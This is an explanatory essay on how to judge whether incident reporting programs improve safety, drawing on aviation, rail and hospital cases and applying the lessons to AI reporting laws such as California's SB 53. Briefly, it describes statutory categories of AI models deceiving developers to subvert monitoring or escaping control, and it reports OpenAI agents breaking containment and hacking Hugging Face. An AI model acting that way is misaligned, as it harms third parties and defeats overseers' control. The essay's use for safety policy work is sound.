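# How to tell whether an incident reporting program made anything safer: study designs and their use for AI

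## Reporting programs and what it takes to credit one with a safety gain

An incident reporting program collects reports of errors, near misses and harm, analyses them, and passes on lessons or fixes. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Aviation, rail, medicine and nuclear power have reporting programs, some voluntary and some compulsory. In the past few years, governments have also begun to impose reporting duties on companies that develop AI. Programs usually aim to learn from small failures before a large one happens, though some exist mainly to hold companies to account.

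The evidence that a reporting program works is often only that harm fell after the program began. The program may have caused the fall, but harm also falls when there is less activity, when equipment improves, when a regulator tightens an unrelated rule, or when an ordinary year follows an unusually bad one. To credit the program, an evaluator needs a believable account of how reports could have prevented accidents and an estimate of how much harm would have occurred without the program.

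### How a report could prevent an accident

An incident report can prevent accidents through a series of steps. Somebody has to notice an event and report it, an analyst has to work out why it happened, and an organisation has to choose a corrective action. The people doing the work then have to change their practice, and that change has to stop harmful events that would otherwise have occurred. If any step fails completely, the program prevents no accidents by this route.

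*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Monitoring software alone might have missed these failures.

People tend to judge reporting programs by the early steps, reporting and analysis, because these are the easiest to count. In the best-known program, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), people in US aviation report to NASA instead of to the regulator that could punish them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares reporting in nine safety-critical industries and describes ASRS as the gold standard for voluntary systems because it has received more than two million reports, regularly sends out feedback on hazards, and has turned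 up information that no other source had. These are real achievements in reporting and analysis, but they don't measure how many crashes the program prevented.

In hospitals the chain often seems to break further along. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* cites an earlier study in which only 3% of reported incidents, after processing, carried a written recommendation on how to avoid a recurrence. Some fixes never get written down, so 3% probably understates what hospitals did. Even a written recommendation improves safety only if the hospital adopts it, staff follow it, and it addresses something that actually injures patients. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II*, a 2018 commentary, argues that health care collects too much incident data and does too little with it, and that this probably discourages staff from reporting at all.

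The last link can fail even when everyone does their job. Suppose several train crews report that they missed a temporary speed restriction because the sign stands behind a bend. The railroad investigates and moves the sign, and crews start slowing down. If trains were never likely to derail there at the higher speed, the number of derailments will not change, even though the program worked at every stage its managers could see.

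A reporting program can also reduce harm without anyone learning from the reports. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari which found that compulsory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because the prospect of reporting deterred firms from careless practices. Whether a program works through learning or deterrence matters to anyone who wants to copy it, because confidentiality helps learning by encouraging people to report, while deterrence depends on exposure to penalties. An evaluator who finds that harm fell still has to ask which of the two caused the fall.

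### What would have happened anyway

The effect of a program is the difference between the harm that occurred and the harm that would have occurred in the same organisations over the same period without the program. Evaluators cannot observe what would have happened without the program (the *counterfactual*), so they have to estimate it from what they can observe. Study designs differ mainly in how they make that estimate.

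In an invented example, a railroad starts a reporting program on January 1. It had 40 derailments in its yards the year before and has 27 the year after, so it can truthfully report a fall of about a third. But it also moved fewer cars, which means that its *exposure*, the amount of activity in which an event could occur, fell too. The *event rate* is the number of events divided by exposure, and the *rate ratio* is the rate after the change divided by the rate before it. A *comparison group* is a set of similar organisations that did not get the program, here some other railroads.

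| | Year before | Year after | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroad with the program | 40 derailments in 2.0 million cars moved (20 per million) | 27 derailments in 1.8 million cars moved (15 per million) | 0.75 |
| Railroads without it | 250 derailments in 10 million cars moved (25 per million) | 200 derailments in 10 million cars moved (20 per million) | 0.80 |

Adjusting for exposure shrinks the fall from about a third to a quarter. The comparison group's rate fell by a fifth without a program. If the first railroad would have improved at the same pace, its rate without the program would have been 20 × 0.80 = 16 per million, or about 29 derailments on the traffic it carried, compared with the 27 it had. The program's apparent effect is therefore a rate 6% lower than expected (15 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.94), or fewer than two derailments, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

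Something other than the program evidently made yards safer that year, perhaps better track inspection. Such a factor is called a *confound*, meaning something other than the program that affects harm and differs between the two situations being compared. The comparison group accounts for track inspection only because inspection improved everywhere, and it can't account for a confound that affected only the first railroad. Suppose that railroad hired a new head of safety in the same month, or joined the program because its managers were already taking safety more seriously than their competitors. The program's estimated benefit would then include the effect of their work.

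### A railroad program, and three questions about it

The Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) is an incident reporting program for US railroads. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, started it as a pilot in 2007. Conductors, engineers, dispatchers, mechanics and other employees report close calls, such as a train missing a temporary speed restriction, to NASA, which has no enforcement role in rail. NASA removes identifying details and passes each report to a Peer Review Team at the railroad, which analyses it and may recommend corrective action. Reporters' identities are kept confidential, and if they promptly report a qualifying event, the railroad waives discipline and the FRA waives enforcement.

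Two features of C3RS matter for evaluation. First, it does not take reports of injuries or, with some exceptions, of accidents that railroads must already report to the government, so the accident figures come from a separate source. Second, few railroads take part. The US Government Accountability Office's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022) gave the number as 23 of nearly 800, and the Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating Railroads* listed 22 in March 2026. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *BOX 7-A Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (2015) mentions a significant reduction in minor yard derailments in preliminary results, but crediting the program with that reduction requires a counterfactual.

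Asking whether C3RS works could mean any of three things. The first is whether railroads are safer for having the program. Answering that means comparing them with railroads that lack it but still have inspections, accident investigations and workers who tell their supervisors when something is wrong, so the program has to improve safety beyond what those already achieve.

Medicine has the longest record on this question, and its results are discouraging. The systematic review *How effective are incident-reporting systems for improving patient safety* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, *Milbank Quarterly*, 2015) found that reporting systems helped to improve processes of care, but found no evidence that even robust systems improved clinical outcomes or safety culture. It also found little evidence that they identified hazards better than other methods of detecting errors. This doesn't prove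 that the systems had no benefit, because a study too small or too short to detect a benefit would also find no evidence of one. Still, no later review of patient outcomes seems to have overturned the finding. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* covers literature up to June 2024, but it examines how staff report and what stops them, not whether patients came to less harm.

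Whether *changing* an existing program helps is a separate question, which requires comparing the new version with the old one. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a 2025 paper, describes the first tests of an intervention to improve hospitals' existing voluntary reporting. Another of Kesari's results also concerns a change to existing programs. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies used the exemption to stay silent even when thieves had taken the encryption key too. According to Wei and Heim, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. That is useful evidence for a legislature drafting an exemption, but it does not establish that a notification law is better than none, because every state in the comparison already had one.

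Another question is whether acting on one particular report helps, and often it obviously does. A crew reports a defective switch, the railroad repairs it, and the switch no longer sends cars down the wrong track. People who run programs collect stories like this, and most of them are probably true. But adding them up doesn't give the effect of the program, because an inspector might have found the same switch a week later, and the staff who handle reports could have spent those hours on other safety work. These possibilities should be taken seriously, given the finding that reporting systems have no clear advantage in identifying hazards.

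### The AI reporting duties an evaluator could study

For AI, the most developed case is California. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended adverse event reporting on the ground that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every bad outcome. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, followed in September of that year, and its main requirements took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which the statute defines as any of these:

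- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), or alters or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

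"Catastrophic" applies only when a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a live portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially.

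The duty applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Very few companies do this. The statute names none, but McKay's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind as examples of the large laboratories it covers. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face the civil penalty for failing to report, which is up to $1 million per violation.

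Most near misses fall outside the definition. A theft of model weights that injures nobody is not reportable under the first clause, nor is a harmless loss of control under the third. Only the deception clause covers events that have not yet done damage. Within the law's first year, OpenAI agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the event did not meet the reporting threshold. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI had called for California to amend the law and expand its safeguards. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, still listed getting the government enough information on serious incidents among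 California's unfinished tasks.

Outsiders will see little of what developers submit. The individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. A developer's report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. None of that measures exposure, so an evaluator could count incidents but not calculate a rate.

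New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). An earlier version tied reportable incidents to critical harm, meaning 100 or more deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The final version adopts California's definition instead, as Sidhu and colleagues explain, and so leaves out the same near misses. Illinois has also enacted a law with incident reporting, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two. All three laws target the developers of the most powerful models, so they cover largely the same companies. This makes it hard to use companies in one state as a comparison group for those in another, as an evaluator could with hospitals in New York and California.

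The European Union's AI Act has two separate reporting duties. One, Article 73, requires providers of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes some software for hiring and for medical devices, to report "serious incidents". The deadline is 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. This duty could eventually cover a great many companies, most of them far from the frontier of AI development. But an amending law moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Few reports under Article 73 are likely before those dates.

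Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and its obligations began in August 2025, separately from the high-risk duties. Providers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so it covers a somewhat larger group than California's law, though still a small one. The Act defines a serious incident as one in which harm has occurred, so neither article covers near misses. According to Wei and Heim, only China and South Korea had also adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025.

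These exclusions may remove most of the incidents a program could learn from. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm. No one knows whether the share is similar for AI incidents, partly because nobody systematically collects the harmless ones. In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted near-miss surveillance system for AI.

AI also does not appear to have an equivalent of ASRS or C3RS, a confidential voluntary channel that protects reporters and passes what they say to people who can fix the problem. Public databases of AI incidents exist, but they rely on open submissions and news reports. California's portal accepts confidential reports from the public, but only about critical safety incidents, and the state may review those reports but does not have to. Several commentators have proposed a voluntary AI system on the aviation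 model. Wei and Heim are unsure that the model would transfer, because competition may make AI developers reluctant to share information and because some of aviation's voluntary programs depend on a partnership with labor unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. They also point to C3RS, which copied ASRS closely. Most railroads did not join it, and some that did later withdrew because they thought the program was not working.

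## How a reporting program changes the count of events

Suppose someone built an ASRS for AI, and recorded AI incidents doubled in its first year. AI systems might have become more dangerous, or developers might have begun to report failures they used to keep to themselves, which would be good news. The count alone can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because a reporting program changes how many events people record and may also reduce how many happen.

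The number of recorded events is the product of three quantities:

recorded events = exposure × true event rate × reporting propensity

The true event rate counts every event that happens per unit of exposure, whether or not anyone records it. *Reporting propensity* is the probability that someone detects and records an event once it has happened. (The formula assumes that each record describes one real event. Duplicates and mistaken reports inflate the count further.)

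At a hypothetical hospital, staff make 1,000 medication errors a year and record 20% of them, or 200. In the year after the hospital starts a reporting program, with the same number of patients, errors fall by 30% to 700, but staff record 40% of them, or 280. Patients are safer, yet recorded errors have risen by 40% (0.7 × 2 = 1.4). Someone who saw only the records would probably conclude that the program had failed.

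The count can also fall while errors rise. Suppose a new manager starts to discipline staff for errors. Errors rise from 1,000 to 1,200, but frightened staff now record 25% of them instead of 40%, so the count falls from 400 to 300. The hospital can then announce a 25% improvement even though errors rose by 20%. Narrowing the definition of an error also lowers the count without making patients safer. For example, the count falls as soon as a new form excludes errors that a nurse catches before the patient takes the drug.

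A low reporting propensity doesn't bias a comparison over time if it stays constant, because it cancels out when the evaluator divides one year's count by another's. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to compare trends in AI harm instead of absolute numbers. But a reporting program is meant to raise the propensity, so its evaluator can't assume it stayed constant.

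Sometimes the formula limits how much of a rise better reporting could explain. Recorded collisions between civil aircraft and wildlife in the United States rose from 1,770 in 1990 to 9,463 in 2012, more than a fivefold increase. Reporting is voluntary, and a 2009 study for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, concluded that people reported only 39% of strikes. Guzzetti (2013), in *FAA's Progress and Challenges in Advancing Safety Oversight Initiatives*, told the US Senate that it was therefore unclear whether strikes had increased or people were reporting more of them. Since people can't report more than 100% of strikes, better reporting could explain the whole rise only if they reported fewer than one strike in five in 1990, which is possible and could be checked.

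### Controller errors in the United States

The FAA also runs US air traffic control. Until 2012 it used the term "operational error" for when a controller let aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Recorded operational errors stayed between 1,234 and 1,391 a year from fiscal 2006 to fiscal 2009. In fiscal 2010 they rose 53%, from 1,234 to 1,887.

The FAA attributed most of the rise in recorded errors to better reporting, through the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP) and a new automated system for detecting errors around airports. ATSAP is a voluntary program in which controllers can report their own errors without punishment, unless they were grossly negligent or broke the law. The FAA started it in July 2008, and it reached every facility by October 2010.

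Congress asked for an independent review, and the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) tested the explanation at the centres that guide aircraft at high altitude. These centres had used software to detect errors automatically for years. The software was an *independent detection channel*, a way of finding events that doesn't depend on anyone choosing to report them, so a promise of immunity wouldn't raise its count. If better reporting explained the whole national rise, the count at these centres should have stayed roughly flat. It rose from 353 to 489, or 39%, far more than chance would produce.

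The Inspector General concluded that part of the rise was real. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how large a part:

| | Fiscal 2009 | Fiscal 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All facilities | 1,234 | 1,887 | +653 (53%) |
| High-altitude centres | 353 | 489 | +136 (39%) |
| All other facilities | 881 | 1,398 | +517 (59%) |
| All other facilities, without 147 reclassified landings | 881 | 1,251 | +370 (42%) |

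The reclassified landings took place in Southern California, where controllers had a waiver that let aircraft landing at the same time fly closer together than usual. In 2010 an FAA oversight office revoked the waiver on safety grounds and relabelled 147 landings as errors. Without those landings, the count outside the centres rose by 42%, almost the same as the rise inside them.

If true errors grew by 39% everywhere, about 475 of the 653 extra recorded errors came from a real increase and 147 from the reclassification, so better reporting could explain only the remaining 30 or so (5%). If true errors did not grow outside the centres, better reporting could explain 370 (57%). Even those can't all be attributed to ATSAP, because the Inspector General found that better radar and voice replay tools had made errors easier to confirm, and that the FAA had become stricter about controllers who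 failed to correct a pilot's faulty readback of an instruction.

The answer therefore depends on how errors near airports changed compared with errors at high altitude, which nobody measured independently. The two kinds of work differ enough that equal growth is only a guess. Errors near airports could have fallen, or risen by more than 39%. Even at the centres, the count was not fully independent, because software flagged the loss of separation but people decided whether the controller was to blame. Better replay tools may have changed those decisions. Heavier traffic is a less likely explanation for the increase, because the rate of the more serious errors also rose, from 2.44 to 3.32 per million operations.

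Another reason to doubt that ATSAP raised the official count is that many of the events reported to it probably never entered that count. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight* (2012) found that about half of ATSAP's event reports described events missing from the FAA's official database when reviewers looked at the reports. To protect the controller's identity, reviewers did not follow up on these events with the facility. ATSAP could have raised the count only indirectly, by making controllers more willing to tell their supervisors about events as well.

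The FAA's claim that most of the rise came from better reporting therefore looks doubtful, though the figures don't rule it out. Guzzetti, an assistant inspector general, told the Senate two months after the audit appeared that the reason for the increase was "unknown". Even if errors did rise, ATSAP may have made flying safer, because they might have risen even faster without it.

### When the definition changes

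The following year's count stayed stable, at 1,895, only because of another decision about definitions. In August 2011, controllers in Charlotte cleared 157 take-offs and landings while a disabled airliner stuck out into the protected area of the runway. The FAA first classified these as runway incursions, then decided that they were not events at all, partly because senior officials judged that safety had not suffered. The Inspector General calculated that the count would have risen by 9% if they had been included.

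Sometimes people misclassify events on purpose. At the Dallas/Fort Worth approach control facility, investigators found that managers had labelled controllers' errors as pilots' errors or "non-events" to report fewer of them. The FAA had missed this practice in its own oversight.

In fiscal 2011 the FAA began to judge itself by the number of high-risk losses of separation per 1,000 recorded losses. Its target was 20 or fewer, and it scored 24.5. If controllers report more of the minor losses, the denominator grows and the score improves, even though flying is no safer. A raw count has the opposite flaw, because the same increase in reporting would make flying look more dangerous.

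Changes in definition can distort national statistics for years. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) decides which injuries and illnesses US employers must log, and the main national survey draws on those logs. The numbers fell through the 1990s. Alexis Herman, then Secretary of Labor, said that a drop of nearly 30% since 1992 showed that employers and workers were making safety a high priority.

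Friedman and Forst (2007), in *The impact of OSHA recordkeeping regulation changes on occupational injury and illness*, attributed 2 million of a 2.4 million decline in cases, or 83%, to changes in the recordkeeping rules, according to The Pump Handle (2007), a public health blog. That leaves about 400,000 cases for safer work and all other causes. The 83% comes from a statistical analysis of the trend, not a recount of injuries under the old rules, so it could include the effect of anything else that changed at about the same time. Even if the rule changes account for only half that share, Herman's claim was badly overstated.

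In Türkiye, by contrast, recorded work injuries rose after a new safety law in 2012. *Asymmetric impact of the 2012 Occupational Health and Safety Law* reports that they had fallen to 627 per 100,000 workers by that year, then reached 2,864 by 2019. It is hard to believe that workplaces became more than four times as dangerous after the law, so employers probably started recording injuries they had previously ignored.

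### What immunity did to the railroads' records

In *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019) studied C3RS at four pilot sites, which they numbered to protect the railroads' identities. Their measures included run-through switches, which occur when a crew drives a train through a switch set for the other track. This can damage the switch and derail the next train.

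At Site 1, a category of recorded incidents consisting mainly of run-through switches rose from 0.3 a month to 2.8, an increase of 841%. Interviewees there said that C3RS had contributed to better tracking. People at Site 2 said that crews used to sometimes try to repair a damaged switch themselves without telling managers, and did not always repair it correctly. Once they had protection from discipline, they could tell a manager, who would have the switch fixed immediately. A railroad that judged its program by recorded run-throughs would have concluded that the program had made safety much worse.

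The cost of incidents caused by human error at Site 1 fell by 53% over the same period, which also suggests that the count of run-throughs rose because more of them were recorded. But the fall in cost was not statistically significant, and the evaluators excluded one month with a derailment that cost over $2 million.

Immunity can also produce a false improvement. An earlier rail study had measured speeding by counting decertifications, in which a locomotive engineer loses the certification needed to drive trains. Ranney and colleagues wanted to do the same, because excess speed was the most common subject of C3RS reports. But an engineer who reported a speeding violation to C3RS escaped decertification for it, so decertifications could fall even if trains went just as fast as before. They dropped the measure and found no other reliable one for speeding.

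A reporting program can also reduce the number of discipline hearings without making anything safer. At Site 3, hearings fell by 39%, from 3.3 a month to 2.0, and the evaluators estimated that the railroad avoided 89 hearings and saved $890,000. The saving may well be real, but part of the fall must come from violations that managers could no longer punish. The evaluators list the fall among the program's "bottom-line" impacts, alongside injuries and derailments. It is useful for calculating what the program cost the railroad, but it is weak evidence that the program improved safety.

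The number of reports is also a poor measure of success. Employees at Site 4 filed 3.10 reports per 100 employees a month, while those at the other sites filed between 0.45 and 1.37 in different periods, but Site 4 was the only site where the evaluators found no safety benefit. Many of its reports lacked the detail needed to work out a cause. The evaluators describe a "get out of jail free" attitude, in which some employees filed mainly to obtain immunity. Labor did not help carry out the fixes. One employee lost six months of work over an offence related to his own report. The share of surveyed workers at the site who were willing to report fell from 82% to 62% by the end.

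Reporting rates also changed for reasons unrelated to danger. At Site 1 the rate dropped by 37% around the time another large safety program began, and at Site 2 it dropped by 40% when staff changed at the outside organization that received the reports.

### Counts of AI incidents

The two best-known public collections of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced project, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Both draw mainly on news reports, so an event is usually counted only if somebody notices that AI was involved and a journalist reports it. When the counts rise, AI systems may have become more harmful per use, people may be using them more, or journalists may have become more interested. Both collections over-represent dramatic events reported in English and miss slow or private harms.

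Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check an incident database against compulsory reports. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these collision reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most 4 incidents in any month, while the state had up to 22. The two monthly counts were barely correlated (0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Allowing for late news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

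The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases of risk, once using each source. The two sources agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Part of the mismatch may arise because the database also covers incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision. Even so, someone relying on the database would have learned almost nothing about when collisions were rising or falling.

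Mengesha and colleagues asked how many conversations there were in 2024 and 2025 in which a US user sought support over suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. They used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for matching incidents and estimate how many cases each one represented. The model found 2 incidents for 2024, which it estimated represented 2 cases, and 12 incidents for 2025, which it estimated represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

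Nearly all of that increase of four to five orders of magnitude came from two entries. Of the 12 incidents in 2025, six concerned individual people, three were reports of safety tests, and three were composite narratives, which describe a general problem rather than a particular event. The two entries were both composite narratives. One drew on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm. OpenAI's figure is a count of people in distress, not of harmful replies, and it was included because the company chose to publish it, so a company that published nothing would have looked safer.

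The OECD monitor returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but many were duplicates, lawsuits about the same deaths, or composite narratives. After the researchers removed duplicates and composites, 1 case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025. The same harm therefore appears to have risen threefold, nearly tenfold or at least five-thousandfold, depending on the count used.

Companies know about many incidents that never reach the news, but they have reasons to keep quiet. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) points out that a company's written record of harm can become evidence against it in court. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, concedes that after eight years the shared system of corporate and government reporting he hoped for has not appeared. If he is right about liability, a court ruling could change the number of recorded incidents without any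 change in the technology. A confidential reporting program for AI that removed the fear of liability could sharply increase the number of recorded incidents. Recorded run-through switches rose sharply at Site 1, but only after about 1.75 years of C3RS, so a rise in AI incidents might also be delayed.

### Getting closer to the true rate

The best remedy is a count that does not depend on the program, such as a hospital count of work injuries. *Temporal trends in occupational injuries treated in US emergency departments, 2012–2019* (Lundstrom, Hendricks and colleagues, 2023) used a national sample of emergency department visits. An employer can't lower that count by leaving an injury out of its log. The count misses injuries that people treat at home or at a family doctor's, and it would mislead if workers changed where they went for care.

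**Automated logs** can serve the same purpose where software can recognise the event. They have to be running long before the program starts, because switching on a new detector raises the count by itself. Somebody also has to review what the logs flag. When the FAA installed its automated system around airports, it investigated only cases in which aircraft had kept less than 70% of the required distance. It expected full use of the system to produce 600 to 900 additional reports a day, and it had 16 investigators. In an AI company, logs could reliably detect an agent that contacts a server outside its permitted list, but they would be much worse at detecting bad medical advice.

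Random audits can estimate the reporting propensity directly. An auditor picks days or workplaces at random, goes through the raw evidence, and checks what share of the events found there also appear in the official record. If the share is 40%, the true number of events is about two and a half times the recorded one. To detect a change in reporting, the auditor has to do this both before and after the program begins.

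Small audits give imprecise answers. In a random sample of 70 ATSAP reports that reviewers had marked as unknown to management, the Inspector General found 4 that mentioned a conversation with a supervisor about the event. The resulting estimate for all 5,279 such reports in fiscal 2011 was 302 wrongly marked reports, plus or minus 241. Audits can also change what they measure. The Pump Handle's summary of Friedman and Forst's study recommends more rigorous audits of employers' records, with publicity before and after. Publicity would make employers more honest, but an evaluator who compared the years before and after it would see recorded injuries rise.

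**Capture-recapture** uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many events occurred, including those nobody recorded. Biologists use it to count fish by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in the next catch are marked. Suppose an official list has 400 events, a confidential program has 300, and 120 appear on both. The official list contains 120 of the program's 300 events, or 40%. If it contains the same share of all events, there were 400 ÷ 0.40 = 1,000 events in total.

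ATSAP's figures allow a rough version of this. In fiscal 2011 it had about 3,200 reports of events already in the official database and about 5,300 of events that were not. This suggests the database caught about 38% of events, or about 41% after correcting for the wrongly marked reports. But these are shares of reports, and several people may report the same event. Reviewers also did not verify the events missing from the database, so some may not have been errors.

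The method's main assumption is that being on one list doesn't make an event more likely to be on the other, and reporting programs tend to violate it. A controller whose error has already come to light has a good reason to file an ATSAP report, because it brings immunity. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. C3RS helped to create the overlap, because employees who had filed a report could safely tell the railroad directly as well. At three of the sites, 44% of reports came from employees who did both. A more basic problem for an evaluation is that the program usually supplies the second list, so no estimate exists for the years before the program began.

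Using **fixed definitions** takes less work. An evaluator can recode old events under the new rule, or apply both rules side by side for a year. The FAA had said how many Southern California landings were in its count, so removing them took one subtraction. This works only if someone has kept enough detail about each event. In January 2012 the FAA replaced "operational errors" with "occurrences", a term that may include other kinds of separation loss. Guzzetti calculated that the most serious errors might have risen from 55 in fiscal 2011 to as many as 275 in fiscal 2012, but could not say whether the figure was accurate.

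**Delay correction** adjusts recent counts for events that have not been recorded yet. Self-driving car incidents took an average of 170 days to reach the AI Incident Database, so the latest months look safer than they were. If past experience shows that 60% of incidents arrive within four months, an analyst can divide the count for a month that ended four months ago by 0.6. If a reporting program then introduces a 15-day deadline, reports will arrive sooner, and an analyst who keeps using the old delays will scale the recent counts up too far.

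An **exposure denominator**, such as miles driven, helps distinguish a technology becoming more harmful from it being used more. Where mileage data existed, Abraham and colleagues found that the number of self-driving car incidents stayed flat while incidents per million miles seemed to fall, though the fall could have been due to chance. Few AI harms have a denominator as good as miles. For deepfakes, the same researchers had to use the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked eight popular software tools, which measures developers' interest better than it measures use. They also used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for public attention, but this can remove real changes in harm, since people search for deepfakes partly because there are more of them.

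For the self-harm question, Mengesha and colleagues estimated both harm and exposure from published usage figures. Harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while conversations in which users sought this kind of support rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The harmful share therefore fell from 60% to 33%. But the 60% is an input to the calculation, taken from OpenAI's tests of how its models handled difficult conversations about suicide. The researchers assumed that the results applied to ordinary conversations and to other companies' chatbots. The improvement is therefore mostly OpenAI's own test result multiplied by an estimate of how many people use chatbots. The researchers gave only a 59% probability to their conclusion that harm per conversation was falling while use grew.

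Developers have much better denominators, such as the number of conversations on a subject or the hours that agents work, but California does not require these figures in their incident reports.

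## Why before-and-after comparisons mislead: trends, disasters and simultaneous reforms

Suppose an independent channel catches every event both before and after a reporting program starts, so a lower count means that fewer events happened. The program may still have contributed nothing to the drop. Harm may have been falling for years already, the program may have started just after an unusually bad year, or other reforms may have started at the same time.

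### Harm that was already falling

A *secular trend* is a long-run rise or fall in the event rate that would have continued without the program. In the invented series below, events fall by 5% a year because equipment keeps improving. A reporting program starts at the beginning of year 4 and has no effect.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 100 | 95 | 90 | 86 | 81 | 77 |

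The yearly average is 95 before the program and about 81 after it, so the program seems to have cut events by 14%. Collecting more data makes the error worse. With five years on each side, the apparent reduction is 23%, because the midpoints of the two periods are five years apart instead of three.

Transport Scotland acknowledged that an official yearly bulletin on Scotland's speed cameras generally compared accidents in the three years before installation with those in the most recent three years. The bulletin made no allowance for the national decline in serious collisions. This method makes a camera look more effective the longer it has been installed. If collisions fall by 5% a year everywhere, a camera with no effect will seem to have cut them by 40% once the two periods are ten years apart.

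A rising trend can hide a real benefit. If the event rate would have risen by 5% a year without the program, and the program kept it 14% below that trend, the average rate for the three years after the program began would be almost the same as for the three years before.

One remedy is to estimate the earlier trend and project it forward, as an interrupted time series does. Another is to check whether organisations without the program improved too. Hospital researchers have often done this and found that participants in several seemingly successful programs had improved little more than their comparison groups.

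The Safer Patients Initiative was one of these, a program by the Health Foundation, a British charity, to make whole hospitals safer through better leadership and specific changes such as stricter infection control. Its evaluators faced the same problem of attribution, though it was not a reporting program. *Multiple component patient safety intervention in English hospitals* (Benning, Dixon-Woods and colleagues, 2011) compared nine hospitals in the initiative's second phase with nine matched hospitals outside the initiative.

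The share of pneumonia patients whose severity doctors scored with the recommended system rose from 2% to 42% in the participating hospitals, but it also rose from 2% to 21% in the comparison hospitals. In the participating hospitals, use of soap and hand rub rose sharply and rates of two common hospital infections, *C. difficile* and MRSA, fell. Soap use and infection rates changed about as much in the comparison hospitals. An evaluator who saw only the participating hospitals would probably have declared the initiative a success. Benning and colleagues remark that they might have reached a different conclusion without the comparison hospitals.

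The initiative may still have helped. Severity scoring improved about twice as much in the participating hospitals, but each of these percentages rests on only 50 to 60 patients, so the study could neither confirm a large benefit nor rule one out. Other measures had little room to improve. For example, surgical teams already followed the standard for preventive antibiotics in more than 94% of cases before the initiative began.

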